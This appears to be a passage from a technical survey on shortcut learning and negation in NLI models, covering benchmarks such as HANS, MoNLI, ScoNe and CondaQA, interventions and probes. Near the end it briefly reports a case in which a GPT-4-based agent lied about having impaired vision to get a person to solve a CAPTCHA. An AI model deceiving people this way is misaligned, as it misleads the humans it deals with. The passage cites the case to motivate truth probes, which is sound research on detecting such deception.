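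A single run is therefore weak evidence about a type of model. In the original HANS experiment, BERT got none of the swapped sentences right, but the average over 100 copies is 19 percent. The standard deviation on all non-entailed overlap pairs was 12 points, so two copies picked at random will often differ by more than ten points. Scores also vary between runs with methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to rely less on the shortcuts they had found, which raised its average on these pairs from 9.5 to 54.3 percent, but the new scores had a spread of 18.9 points across three runs.

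### HANS in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuned BERT models still fail HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained ten models, which answered "entailment" on 94.7 percent of the pairs and had an average accuracy of 52 percent. Since half of the pairs are entailments, the models must have classified about 97 percent of the entailments correctly, but only 7 percent of the other pairs.

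GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, did much better without any fine-tuning, scoring 82 percent on HANS and 91 percent on MultiNLI. The gap between these scores is larger than it looks, because guessing gives a score of 50 percent on HANS and 33 percent on MultiNLI. GPT-4o covered 64 percent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on HANS and about 86 percent on MultiNLI.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like description of who does what to whom in each sentence. Its HANS score rose to 87 percent, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75 percent. They found that these descriptions exaggerate small differences in wording and make the model more likely to answer "non-entailment". A higher HANS score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands sentence structure better.

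Small models may contain grammatical information that they don't fully use. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied Pythia 1B, a 2023 model with about a billion parameters. Three of its attention heads help connect "who" with its verb in sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked". Amplifying the output of these heads improved the model's performance on HANS, although Kumon and Yanaka had identified them with a different task.

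None of these studies tests a leading 2026 model on HANS. Current models would probably beat GPT-4o's 82 percent, since the ones Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did well on new NLI pairs, but those pairs were not designed to make word overlap misleading.

### Overlap without a biased training set

*Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) shows that the remedy suggested by the MultiNLI counts, training on data where overlap doesn't predict the label, may not be enough. The paper uses SWAG, a dataset in which a model reads a description of a situation and picks the most plausible continuation. A classifier that uses only word overlap gets 65 percent on MultiNLI but 26 percent on SWAG, about the same as guessing.

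Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong continuation in each SWAG question with a scrambled copy of the description. For "Someone holds up a key", the new option was "a key holds up someone". Models such as BERT, fine-tuned on SWAG, mostly chose the new option and scored below chance. They can't have learned from SWAG that overlap signals the right answer. Their preference may come from pre-training, or they may simply favor a continuation on the same topic because they never had to reject a scrambled copy during fine-tuning.

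### Training data that fit two rules

A classifier can fail HANS because it can't represent the relevant grammar, or because it can represent the grammar but relies on an easier rule. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, designed a test suite called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) to distinguish these cases. They trained a model on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, then tested it on sentences where the two rules give different labels.

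In these simplified examples, the grammatical rule is "the main verb ends in -ing" and the surface rule is "the sentence contains 'the'":

| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cats who ate the mice were purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | Cats who were eating some mice purred | no | no | 0 |
| Testing | Cats who ate some mice were purring | yes | no | 1 |
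| Testing | Cats who were eating the mice purred | no | yes | 0 |

A model that has learned to look for "the" gets every test sentence wrong. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on the test sentences, which is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. The real test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a template.

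MSGS pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, which makes 20 tasks. The grammatical features include an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep" as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features include sentence length, "the" as the first word, "the" before "a", and title case. Nine control tasks test each feature separately, with no competing rule. If a model fails a control, its results on the tasks with that feature don't count, because those tasks are meant to show which rule a model adopts when it could learn either.

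Warstadt and colleagues trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text, and also tested the public version of RoBERTa. Most of the models passed most of the controls, though those pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager to" construction. When the training data fit both a surface rule and a grammatical rule, all twelve still relied more on surface rules overall. Only the public RoBERTa, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, often used the grammatical rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

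They then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models with more pre-training needed fewer of these:

| Words of pre-training text | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch, even at 1 percent |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3 and 1 percent |
| 1 billion | between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
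| About 30 billion | mixed results with none |

So the models learned to represent these features long before they learned to prefer them. Their preferences also depended on which surface rule was available. Most models ignored sentence length even without extra help, but strongly preferred capitalization to grammar.

The models trained on less text were also smaller, to keep them from memorizing it, and the public RoBERTa was trained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the number of words alone. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports a similar gap between control and ambiguous tasks for small models in a competition that used 11 of the MSGS tasks.

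### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A strong enough surface pattern in later training can still cause errors in today's models, even though training on far more than 30 billion words might be expected to make them rely more on meaning than on such patterns.

A classifier can also rely on the style of a whole text. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model rewrite short, emotion-labeled texts in a formal or casual style, and made the formal style more common for the more intense emotions. BERT scored 89.1 percent on test texts with the same pattern and 30.2 percent on texts with the pattern reversed.

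Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a link between subject areas and sentence patterns, which they define as sequences of parts of speech. They took OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned them on 21,606 statements based on Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague so that it gave no hint of the subject area, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

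The models then had to complete statements in five versions. Each version used either the pattern that belonged to that kind of fact or a pattern from another subject area. Here are the results for the largest model, with simpler examples that Shaib and colleagues use to explain the idea:

| Version | Example | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
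| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

When sentences kept the training wording but used a pattern from another area, the three models lost between 41 and 54 points, and the largest model lost the most. When sentences kept the usual pattern, swapping in antonyms barely lowered the models' scores, even though it turned the statement into nonsense or its opposite. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

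The scores for random words complicate this conclusion. These prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should have done well on them. The 13 percent result suggests that the models also needed fluent or familiar wording.

The vague wording also makes the drop less surprising. Paris has an "association" with a country, a river and many people, and often the model could use only the sentence pattern to work out which fact to supply. The experiment shows that models can learn to link a sentence pattern to a kind of fact when the data contain few other clues, but it does not show how strongly they rely on patterns when the wording is clear.

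Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this special training on classification tasks, including tweet sentiment. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on the tweets was 85 percent with "in-domain" prompts and 48 percent with "cross-domain" prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 and 36 percent, respectively.

Shaib and colleagues counted a prompt as in-domain for a given text if the model had answered correctly with the prompt's original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A prompt that failed once will tend to fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the cause, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from this sorting. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on the prompts. They did not test reasoning models.

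### Is "not" a shortcut?

These experiments work because the designers knew which cue was irrelevant. In ordinary data, researchers disagree about how to tell. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a strict answer. In a task meant to test language understanding, they argue, no single word should predict the label. If $x_i$ is the presence of a word and there are $K$ labels, then every label $y$ should satisfy

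$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

Gardner and colleagues argue that even the word "amazing" should not predict praise by itself, because a competent reader also understands "hardly amazing". They accept that a practical sentiment classifier can benefit from the correlation between the word and praise, but they object to treating the classifier's success as evidence of understanding.

They test for violations by comparing the observed share $\hat{p}$ of a label among $n$ occurrences of a word with the expected share $p_0$:

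$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

In the invented NLI dataset from the first section, 300 of the 400 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions. With three equally common labels, $p_0$ is 1/3, so $z$ is 17.7. The threshold for SNLI, corrected for testing 28,000 different words, is about 5, so "not" is clearly a shortcut by this standard.

A weak correlation can also pass the threshold if the word is common enough. A word that appears with the contradiction label 36 percent of the time passes after about 7,800 occurrences. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest $z$ scores for the neutral label. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word as input, words with high $z$ scores raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low $z$ scores. They caution that a model may treat the same words differently in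 a full sentence.

Editing the data can remove these correlations, but according to Gardner and colleagues, only about half the edits should change the label. If every edit reverses the label, a word the editor leaves alone becomes associated with the opposite label. In one set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks when this condition matches the goal of robustness, meaning that a classifier keeps working on data from another source. His alternative criterion is whether the label would change if only one part of the sentence changed. Suppose reviewers in one dataset like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was great" leaves the sentiment the same. The correlation is spurious and could easily reverse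 in reviews from another city.

"Not" is different, because adding or removing it can reverse the label. Here are three invented datasets of 2,000 reviews, using the kinds of sentence in Eisenstein's example:

| | Label | Unbalanced | "Not" balanced | Both words balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was great | positive | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| The pizza was not disappointing | positive | 100 | 300 | 500 |
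| The pizza was disappointing | negative | 700 | 700 | 500 |
| The pizza was not great | negative | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Share of "not" reviews that are negative | | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of "great" reviews that are positive | | 75% | 70% | 50% |

In the unbalanced dataset, both "not" and "great" are shortcuts by Gardner and colleagues' standard. Neither is a shortcut by Eisenstein's standard, because changing either word reverses the label. If only "not" is balanced across the labels, "great" still predicts the label. Both words can meet the strict condition only if half of all reviews contain a negation, which would be true of hardly any natural collection. In a dataset balanced this way, the label still depends on "not" just as much, although the word alone no longer predicts it.

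Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be a spurious cue, and that deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task. He also points out that neither criterion separates "not" from "great", although intuitively only "great" expresses sentiment on its own.

However, his criterion can miss a danger. A classifier that learns from the unbalanced dataset to treat "not" as a sign of a negative review will do worse wherever people often write "not disappointing", even though "not" does affect the label. The strict condition is the better guide for a test suite, because a classifier that uses only one of the two words scores 50 percent on the fully balanced reviews. But using the strict condition to clean training data would remove the useful fact that "great" is usually praise.

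Whether a correlation is spurious can even depend on how "not" is used. If irrelevant negations, as in "I had not been there before", were more common in negative reviews, their correlation with negative sentiment would be spurious by both standards.

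## Whether a failure lies in the training data or in the model

A classifier may fail a negation test because its training data had too few sentences in which negation matters, or because it can't learn from such sentences. Developers can fix the first problem by adding examples, but the second requires a different model. The test can also be at fault, if its sentences are odd in a way that has little to do with negation.

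### One noun, with and without "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a test called MoNLI to separate a gap in the data from a limit of the model. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. Either sentence can then serve as the premise:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
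|---|---|---|
| The children are holding flowers | The children are holding plants | entailment |
| The children are holding plants | The children are holding flowers | neutral |
| The children are not holding flowers | The children are not holding plants | neutral |
| The children are not holding plants | The children are not holding flowers | entailment |

MoNLI has 1,476 sentence pairs without "not" and 1,202 with it, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on both sets. Geiger and colleagues removed unnatural sentences and used only replacement nouns that occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words are unlikely to be the reason if a classifier trained on SNLI fails.

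They tested four models, all now outdated, after training on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without word order | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 |
| Plain recurrent network | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| ESIM (recurrent, with attention) | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT's score of 2.2 percent is more informative than 50 percent would have been. A classifier can score 50 percent by guessing, by always giving the same label or by handling half the sentences properly. To get nearly every pair wrong, it has to distinguish the two labels and then give the wrong one. Reversing BERT's answers would raise its score to 97.8 percent.

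The obvious explanation is that BERT has learned that flowers are plants but ignores "not". Such a classifier would give each negated pair the label that is correct without "not". If it is right on 94.4 percent of the pairs without "not", it should be right on about 5.6 percent of the pairs with it, which is close to what BERT scored. By the same reasoning, ESIM should have scored about 13 percent, but it scored 39.4 percent, so its errors must be more mixed.

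### Supplying the missing examples

Only 38 of SNLI's more than half a million training pairs have a negation in both sentences, so training on it barely penalized BERT for ignoring "not" in such pairs. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 of them, left the results almost unchanged. A gap in the data could still explain this, because a pair can contain two negations without depending on the reversal that MoNLI tests. Yanaka and colleagues found that downward inferences are very rare in MultiNLI.

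Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the models on negated MoNLI pairs. The training pairs used nouns such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the 200 test pairs used different ones, such as "dog", "building" and "ball". With a random split, a classifier could have memorized that "plants" followed by "flowers" is labeled entailment when "not" is present.

BERT's score on the negated test pairs rose to 90.0 percent, while its SNLI score fell only slightly, from 90.8 to 90.5. So BERT could learn the reversal, and its original failure came mostly from the training data. ESIM scored higher on the negated pairs, at 96.2 percent, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9 to 56.9.

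However, every pair in this extra training contained "not", so BERT could have learned to reverse its answer whenever two sentences differ in a single noun, with or without a negation. Its SNLI score doesn't rule this out, because SNLI's premises and hypotheses usually differ in much more than one noun. The main results also don't include a score for the pairs without "not" after this training.

### Inoculation

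The procedure comes from Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They measure a model's accuracy on its ordinary test set and on a harder new test, fine-tune it on a few examples like those in the new test, and measure both again. They distinguish three outcomes:

| New test | Ordinary test | What Liu and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | Unchanged | The original training data lacked such examples |
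| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a weakness that examples don't fix |
| Better or not | Worse | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has shortcuts that the other lacks |

A useful summary is the share of the original gap that the extra training closes. If $o$ is the accuracy on the ordinary test before the extra training, and $a$ and $a'$ are the accuracies on the new test before and after it, then

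$$\text{share closed} = \frac{a' - a}{o - a}$$

For BERT on the negated MoNLI pairs, this ratio is (90.0 − 2.2)/(90.8 − 2.2), or 99 percent, and BERT lost only 0.3 points on SNLI. ESIM lost 31 points on SNLI, which suggests that the datasets conflict.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to the tests of Naik and colleagues, using ESIM and another model from before BERT. With only 100 examples, ESIM closed more than 90 percent of the gap on the test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. It did equally well when the appended phrase was "and true is true". Neither model improved much on misspelled words or lengthened premises, although lengthened premises had lowered ESIM's score by only 2.5 points to begin with.

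The added phrase never affects the label, so ESIM only has to learn to ignore that phrase, as the recurrent network that Naik and colleagues retrained had done. ESIM's results after training on 100 examples therefore don't show that it learned negation.

A test of reasoning with numbers shows the problem more clearly. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which are surely too few to learn arithmetic from. Its accuracy on MultiNLI also dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80 percent on this test. For instance, 35 percent of the test's pairs had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95 percent of those were neutral. ESIM had probably learned patterns specific to this test that made it less accurate on MultiNLI.

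When a model doesn't improve after inoculation, the cause is also hard to diagnose, because more examples or different training settings might have helped. A failed inoculation is therefore weaker evidence of a limit in the model than a successful one is of a gap in the training data.

### Thirty-six phenomena

Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, used inoculation on a much larger scale. They collected datasets for 36 phenomena, from word meaning to common sense, and converted them to NLI. Their model was a RoBERTa trained on four NLI datasets, now outdated, and they gave it 10 to 1,000 examples per label. It reached high accuracy on about 64 percent of the phenomena and did not improve significantly on 25 percent.

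They then checked how much of this success a classifier could achieve by reading only the hypotheses. On a third of the phenomena, both this classifier and the full model scored high, so the full model may have relied on shortcuts. On another 30.6 percent, only the full model scored high. These two groups make up the 64 percent, so only about half of the successful inoculations are good evidence that the model used both sentences.

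Chen and Gao also divided each dataset into easy and hard examples, according to how much the text had helped a fine-tuned model predict the correct label. They trained on one part and tested on the other. The model did well in every combination for 22.2 percent of the phenomena and failed to carry over what it had learned for 58.3 percent. These are the accuracies for three of the datasets:

| Training → test | Negation | Quantifiers | Monotonicity |
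|---|---|---|---|
| Easy → easy | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| Easy → hard | 99 | 99 | 41 |
| Hard → easy | 99 | 96 | 40 |
| Hard → hard | 99 | 99 | 96 |

On monotonicity, the model learned a rule that worked on the easy part of the data and failed on the hard part. Chen and Gao's split probably exaggerates this difference. The hard part contains examples that a model's usual rule mislabels, so training on the easy part strengthens that rule.

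Dataset names are a poor guide to what a model can do. By Chen and Gao's measure, "negation" was among the easiest of the 36 datasets and "monotonicity" was the hardest, but MoNLI's negated pairs test both at once. A model could presumably score 99 percent on an easy negation dataset and still fail MoNLI.

### Six arrangements of "not"

*ScoNe* (2023) extends MoNLI with sentences in which "not" is present but doesn't affect the noun, and with double negation. Its NLI version has six sets of pairs. In the invented examples below, the hypothesis repeats the premise with "animal" instead of "dog". The last three columns show whether three simple rules give the correct label:

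| Premise | Correct label | Ignore "not" | Reverse if there is any "not" | Reverse once for each "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a dog | entailment | right | right | right |
| The man, who is not tall, owns a dog | entailment | right | wrong | wrong |
| The man, who is not tall and not old, owns a dog | entailment | right | wrong | right |
| The man does not own a dog | neutral | wrong | right | right |
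| The man, who is not tall, does not own a dog | neutral | wrong | right | wrong |
| It is not true that the man does not own a dog | entailment | right | wrong | right |

The six sets are equally large, so a classifier that ignores "not" but is otherwise perfect scores 67 percent on average. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, fine-tuned the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and got averages of 62.8 and 64.4 percent, which a model can reach without understanding negation at all. The same two models scored only 6.0 percent on the negated MoNLI pairs, so they were almost certainly ignoring "not".

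But after fine-tuning on the test's own training pairs, BERT scored between 93.5 and 98.5 percent on each of the six sets, and RoBERTa between 97.5 and 100. None of the three rules could score that high on all six, and neither could a classifier that reversed its answer for every pair. This largely removes the doubt about MoNLI, since such models can evidently learn to take account of where "not" appears.

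The near-perfect scores on *ScoNe* don't show whether the models have learned negation in general. *ScoNe* mostly uses the word "not", and its labels depend on the relation between two nouns. A model could learn just six sentence layouts and the right answer for each. One could check this by training it on five of the layouts and testing it on the sixth, or by training it with "not" and testing it with "without" or "unable". Tan and Blanco don't try this. They consider the near-perfect scores too high for comparing models, so they use the versions trained on SNLI instead.

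The test format can also make a model look worse than it is. According to *ScoNe*, OpenAI's InstructGPT models failed badly on the NLI pairs but succeeded when similar inferences were embedded in short narratives. Testing them only on the NLI pairs would have led to the wrong conclusion that they couldn't reason with "not" at all.

### Four versions of the same passage

One way to make a format harder to exploit is to let people write the questions and then vary the text behind them. *CONDAQA* (2022) does this with 14,182 question-answer pairs and over 200 negation cues. Online workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation, then edited each passage in three ways. Here is an invented example for the question "Could people visit the museum in May?":

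| Version | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum was unable to open in May | no |
| Paraphrase | The museum could not open in May | no |
| Changed scope | The museum opened in May but was unable to open its café | yes |
| Negation removed | The museum was able to open in May | yes |

A model that answers "no" every time gets half of these right. The dataset therefore also has a stricter score called group consistency, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly for every passage in a group (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*). In the museum example, always answering "no" scores zero by this measure.

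The best model in the original study, UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 73.3 percent, but its group consistency was only 42 percent, compared with 81 percent for people. The model had more trouble when the meaning changed than when only the wording did. Its consistency was 72.8 percent on groups with just the original and the paraphrase, and 55.7 percent on groups with just the original and the version with changed scope.

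Tan and Blanco's figures for the large BERT are a starker example of this. After fine-tuning on the dataset's own training questions, its accuracy was 46.8 percent and its consistency over all four versions was 2.2 percent. It was right on both the original and the paraphrase for 44.9 percent of the questions, so it seldom lost a correct answer when only the wording changed. But it was right on both the original and the changed scope for only 16.0 percent. Training on a test's own examples is not enough for a high score when the questions vary this much.

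### Training on 214 negation cues

Tan and Blanco tested whether general training on negation would help. They used Rezaei and Blanco's task, in which a model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" might precede "It didn't display any images". A program can find any number of such examples in ordinary text without human labelling.

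Earlier work had concentrated on "not", "n't" and "never". Tan and Blanco collected over 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia with 214 cues, of which 167 are words with an affix, like "unable" or "careless", 36 are other single words and 11 are phrases like "no longer". They gave the models extra training on one type of cue or on all three, then fine-tuned them on CondaQA. These are the results:

| Cues in the extra training | BERT: accuracy | BERT: group consistency | RoBERTa: accuracy | RoBERTa: group consistency |
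|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.8 | 2.2 | 54.1 | 12.7 |
| Single words | 48.3 | 3.7 | 65.2 | 30.7 |
| Phrases | 48.9 | 4.6 | 65.4 | 29.1 |
| Affixes | 50.1 | 6.7 | 68.0 | 33.4 |
| All three types | 48.6 | 4.5 | 65.3 | 29.1 |

Affixes helped most, possibly in part because their examples were more varied. "Not" makes up 42 percent of the single-word examples, while "unable", the most common affixed word, makes up only 10 percent of the affix examples. To check this, Tan and Blanco used six cues of each type, with the same number of examples for each cue. Affixes still helped all four models most, but by at most 1.9 points over phrases and 4.0 over single words. On the other tests, affixes were not always the best choice.

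RoBERTa's large gain may not have much to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models to recognize consecutive sentences in text without negation. This lowered the CondaQA scores of BERT and two small Llama models, and they conclude that this kind of training does harm. But it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 54.1 to 63.9 percent. That is 9.8 points, or about 70 percent of the 13.9 that RoBERTa gained from affixes.

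The extra training also did little to improve accuracy on MoNLI. The best RoBERTa version, trained on phrases and then on SNLI, got 21.5 percent of the negated pairs right, which is far below chance. Learning to predict that a negation is coming doesn't teach a model what follows from it. A model learns this much better from a thousand MoNLI pairs than from more than half a million Wikipedia sentences.

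No model in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters, and the Llama models gained at most 1.5 points on CondaQA. The results are a reasonable guide for someone fine-tuning a small classifier, but not for someone using the leading models of 2026.

### Swapping parts of a model's internal state

Even a perfect score leaves open how a classifier reaches its answers. For MoNLI, a correct procedure is short enough to write down:

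1. Work out whether the noun in the hypothesis is more general or more specific than the one in the premise.
2. Check whether the sentences contain "not".
3. If they do, reverse the relation. Answer "entailment" if the result is "more general" and "neutral" if it is "more specific".

Geiger and colleagues looked for signs that their fine-tuned BERT works this way. If it does, some part of its internal state should hold the relation between the nouns before "not" reverses it. They considered three positions in the text at each of BERT's 12 layers, and probes could read the relation from 34 of these 36 places. This doesn't show which of those places the model uses, if any, because a probe can show only that information is present.

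An interchange intervention can show whether the model uses the relation between two nouns. Suppose BERT is processing the pair "The children are not holding plants" and "The children are not holding flowers", where the correct answer is entailment. Partway through, the researchers replace the vector at one place with the vector from the same place for the pair "A pug is running" and "A dog is running". If that place holds the noun relation and BERT uses it, BERT now treats the second noun as more general than the first instead of more specific, reverses the relation because of "not", and outputs "neutral".

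The prediction is surprising enough to be a good test, because the correct label for both pairs is entailment. BERT can't arrive at "neutral" by copying either answer. In general, if $r(i)$ is the noun relation in pair $i$ and $y(i)$ is the procedure's answer to that pair, then replacing the vector with the one from pair $j$ should give

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} y(i) & \text{if } r(i) = r(j) \\ \text{the other label} & \text{if } r(i) \neq r(j) \end{cases}$$

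After some trial runs, Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising of the 36 places, the hypothesis noun at the third layer. They made about 7 million swaps there, one for every combination of two MoNLI pairs, and searched for groups of pairs within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs. If swaps affected the answers at random, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely.

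That is easy to satisfy, since vectors for similar nouns would behave alike in almost any network. The four groups also cover only 245 of the 2,678 pairs, or 9 percent, and the largest draws on a narrow range of nouns. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT follows the procedure "at least partially". BERT may follow it more fully than they found, because they tested only one place thoroughly and their search could have missed larger groups.

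### Matching events and comparing polarity

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, used a more refined version of the method on language models not fine-tuned for the task. Each prompt gives one or three statements, such as "Jack did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "Jack visited PlaceA". The model has to answer that the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

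They propose that a model first looks for a statement about the same event as the claim, with the same person, action and object. If there is none, the answer is "cannot be determined". If there is one, the model compares polarity, meaning whether each sentence affirms or denies the event. Let $m_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ matches the claim and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ and $p_c$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. With at most one match, the answer depends on

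$$r = \sum_i m_i \, p_i \, p_c$$

A value of 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. If both sentences say that Jack did not visit PlaceA, then $r$ is (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the claim is true.

Before looking inside, Doan and colleagues checked which models could do the task at all. These are the percentages that seven open models got right:

| Model | One statement, same event | One statement, different event | Three statements, one relevant |
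|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Only Qwen, Gemma 3 and Phi passed all three tests, scoring over 85 percent on each. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to almost everything, so they got about half of the matching events right. Because they didn't use the three labels properly, their scores don't measure how well they handle "not".

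Doan and colleagues then studied Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Instead of swapping a whole vector, they trained a procedure to find a small part of it, 64 dimensions, that carries one piece of information. The model itself stayed unchanged. They ran several checks to make sure the part didn't carry something else, such as the other prompt's answer. These are the percentages of swaps that had the predicted effect, always for the check with the worst result:

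| Information | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before the answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the statement | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

This fits the proposed steps. The separate polarities are easiest to find where the model has just read the claim, and by the time it answers, mainly information about whether they agree remains. In another experiment, Doan and colleagues started from prompts with no matching event and tried to make the model give a particular answer, "true" or "false". Replacing only the part for matching or only the part for agreement worked at most 12.5 percent of the time. Replacing both worked 62.8 to 98.5 percent of the time,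 depending on the model and the answer.

The part for agreement also worked with forms of negation that its training had not included, such as "never" and "failed to", and it largely worked on 620 examples from MultiNLI. Qwen's own accuracy on those examples was 80.2 percent, and Phi's was 54.8 percent.

But the part may not hold agreement itself. When the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is "true", so the part could instead hold the answer the model is about to give. A further experiment by Doan and colleagues points to a limit of this sort. They took the part from a prompt where the events did not match but the polarity relation was the same, and put it into a prompt where the events did match. If the part held agreement, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5 percent of cases.

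The proposed steps are also too simple for much of English. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the two sentences have different subjects, so the steps return "cannot be determined". A model that compares two sentences also has an easier task than the models Yoon and colleagues studied, which had to produce an answer that "not" did not rule out.

### Probes and test scores

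Interventions like these are laborious, so it would be useful if a simple probe could predict which models do well on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct, from a model's activations, which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others, and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP.

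None of the three probes had a significant relationship with results on BLiMP as a whole. The structural probe, the best known, explained about 5 percent of the differences between models, which could be chance. The probes did no better on subject-verb agreement, where finding the right subject should matter a lot.

The one exception among BLiMP's categories was agreement of reflexives like "herself", where two of the probes predicted the scores. Agarwal and colleagues don't trust this result because their control probe, which recovers only similarities in word meaning, predicted scores on irregular verb forms, even though the two should be unrelated. With so many comparisons, a few such coincidences are likely.

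They also looked at individual sentences from four of the hardest BLiMP sets, on agreement and on questions and similar constructions. For most models, on three of the sets, whether a probe found the crucial link between two words matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40 to 60 percent of the time. The probe could find the link in a sentence that the model got wrong, or miss it in one that the model got right.

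The models may still use grammatical structure but represent it in a form that these probes can't detect. Most of the 32 models also score highly, which leaves little variation to explain. But a developer who wants to know whether a model handles agreement should test it on sentences that require agreement, rather than rely on the accuracy of a syntax probe.

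## Negation as a test of probes that detect true and false statements

A probe is a classifier, so it can learn shortcuts too. Tests with negated statements have shown this in truth probes, which use a language model's internal activations to label a statement true or false.

People want truth probes because a model can output a false statement while containing information that contradicts it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case from OpenAI in which an agent based on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision, though its written reasoning included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot". A working truth probe would not depend on the model's own answer about whether its statement was true, which may also be false.

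### How a truth probe works

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect statements with known labels, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. Run the language model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, at the last word or the final period. The model reads from left to right, so only the end of the statement can carry information about all of it.
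3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from these activations. It never receives the text.
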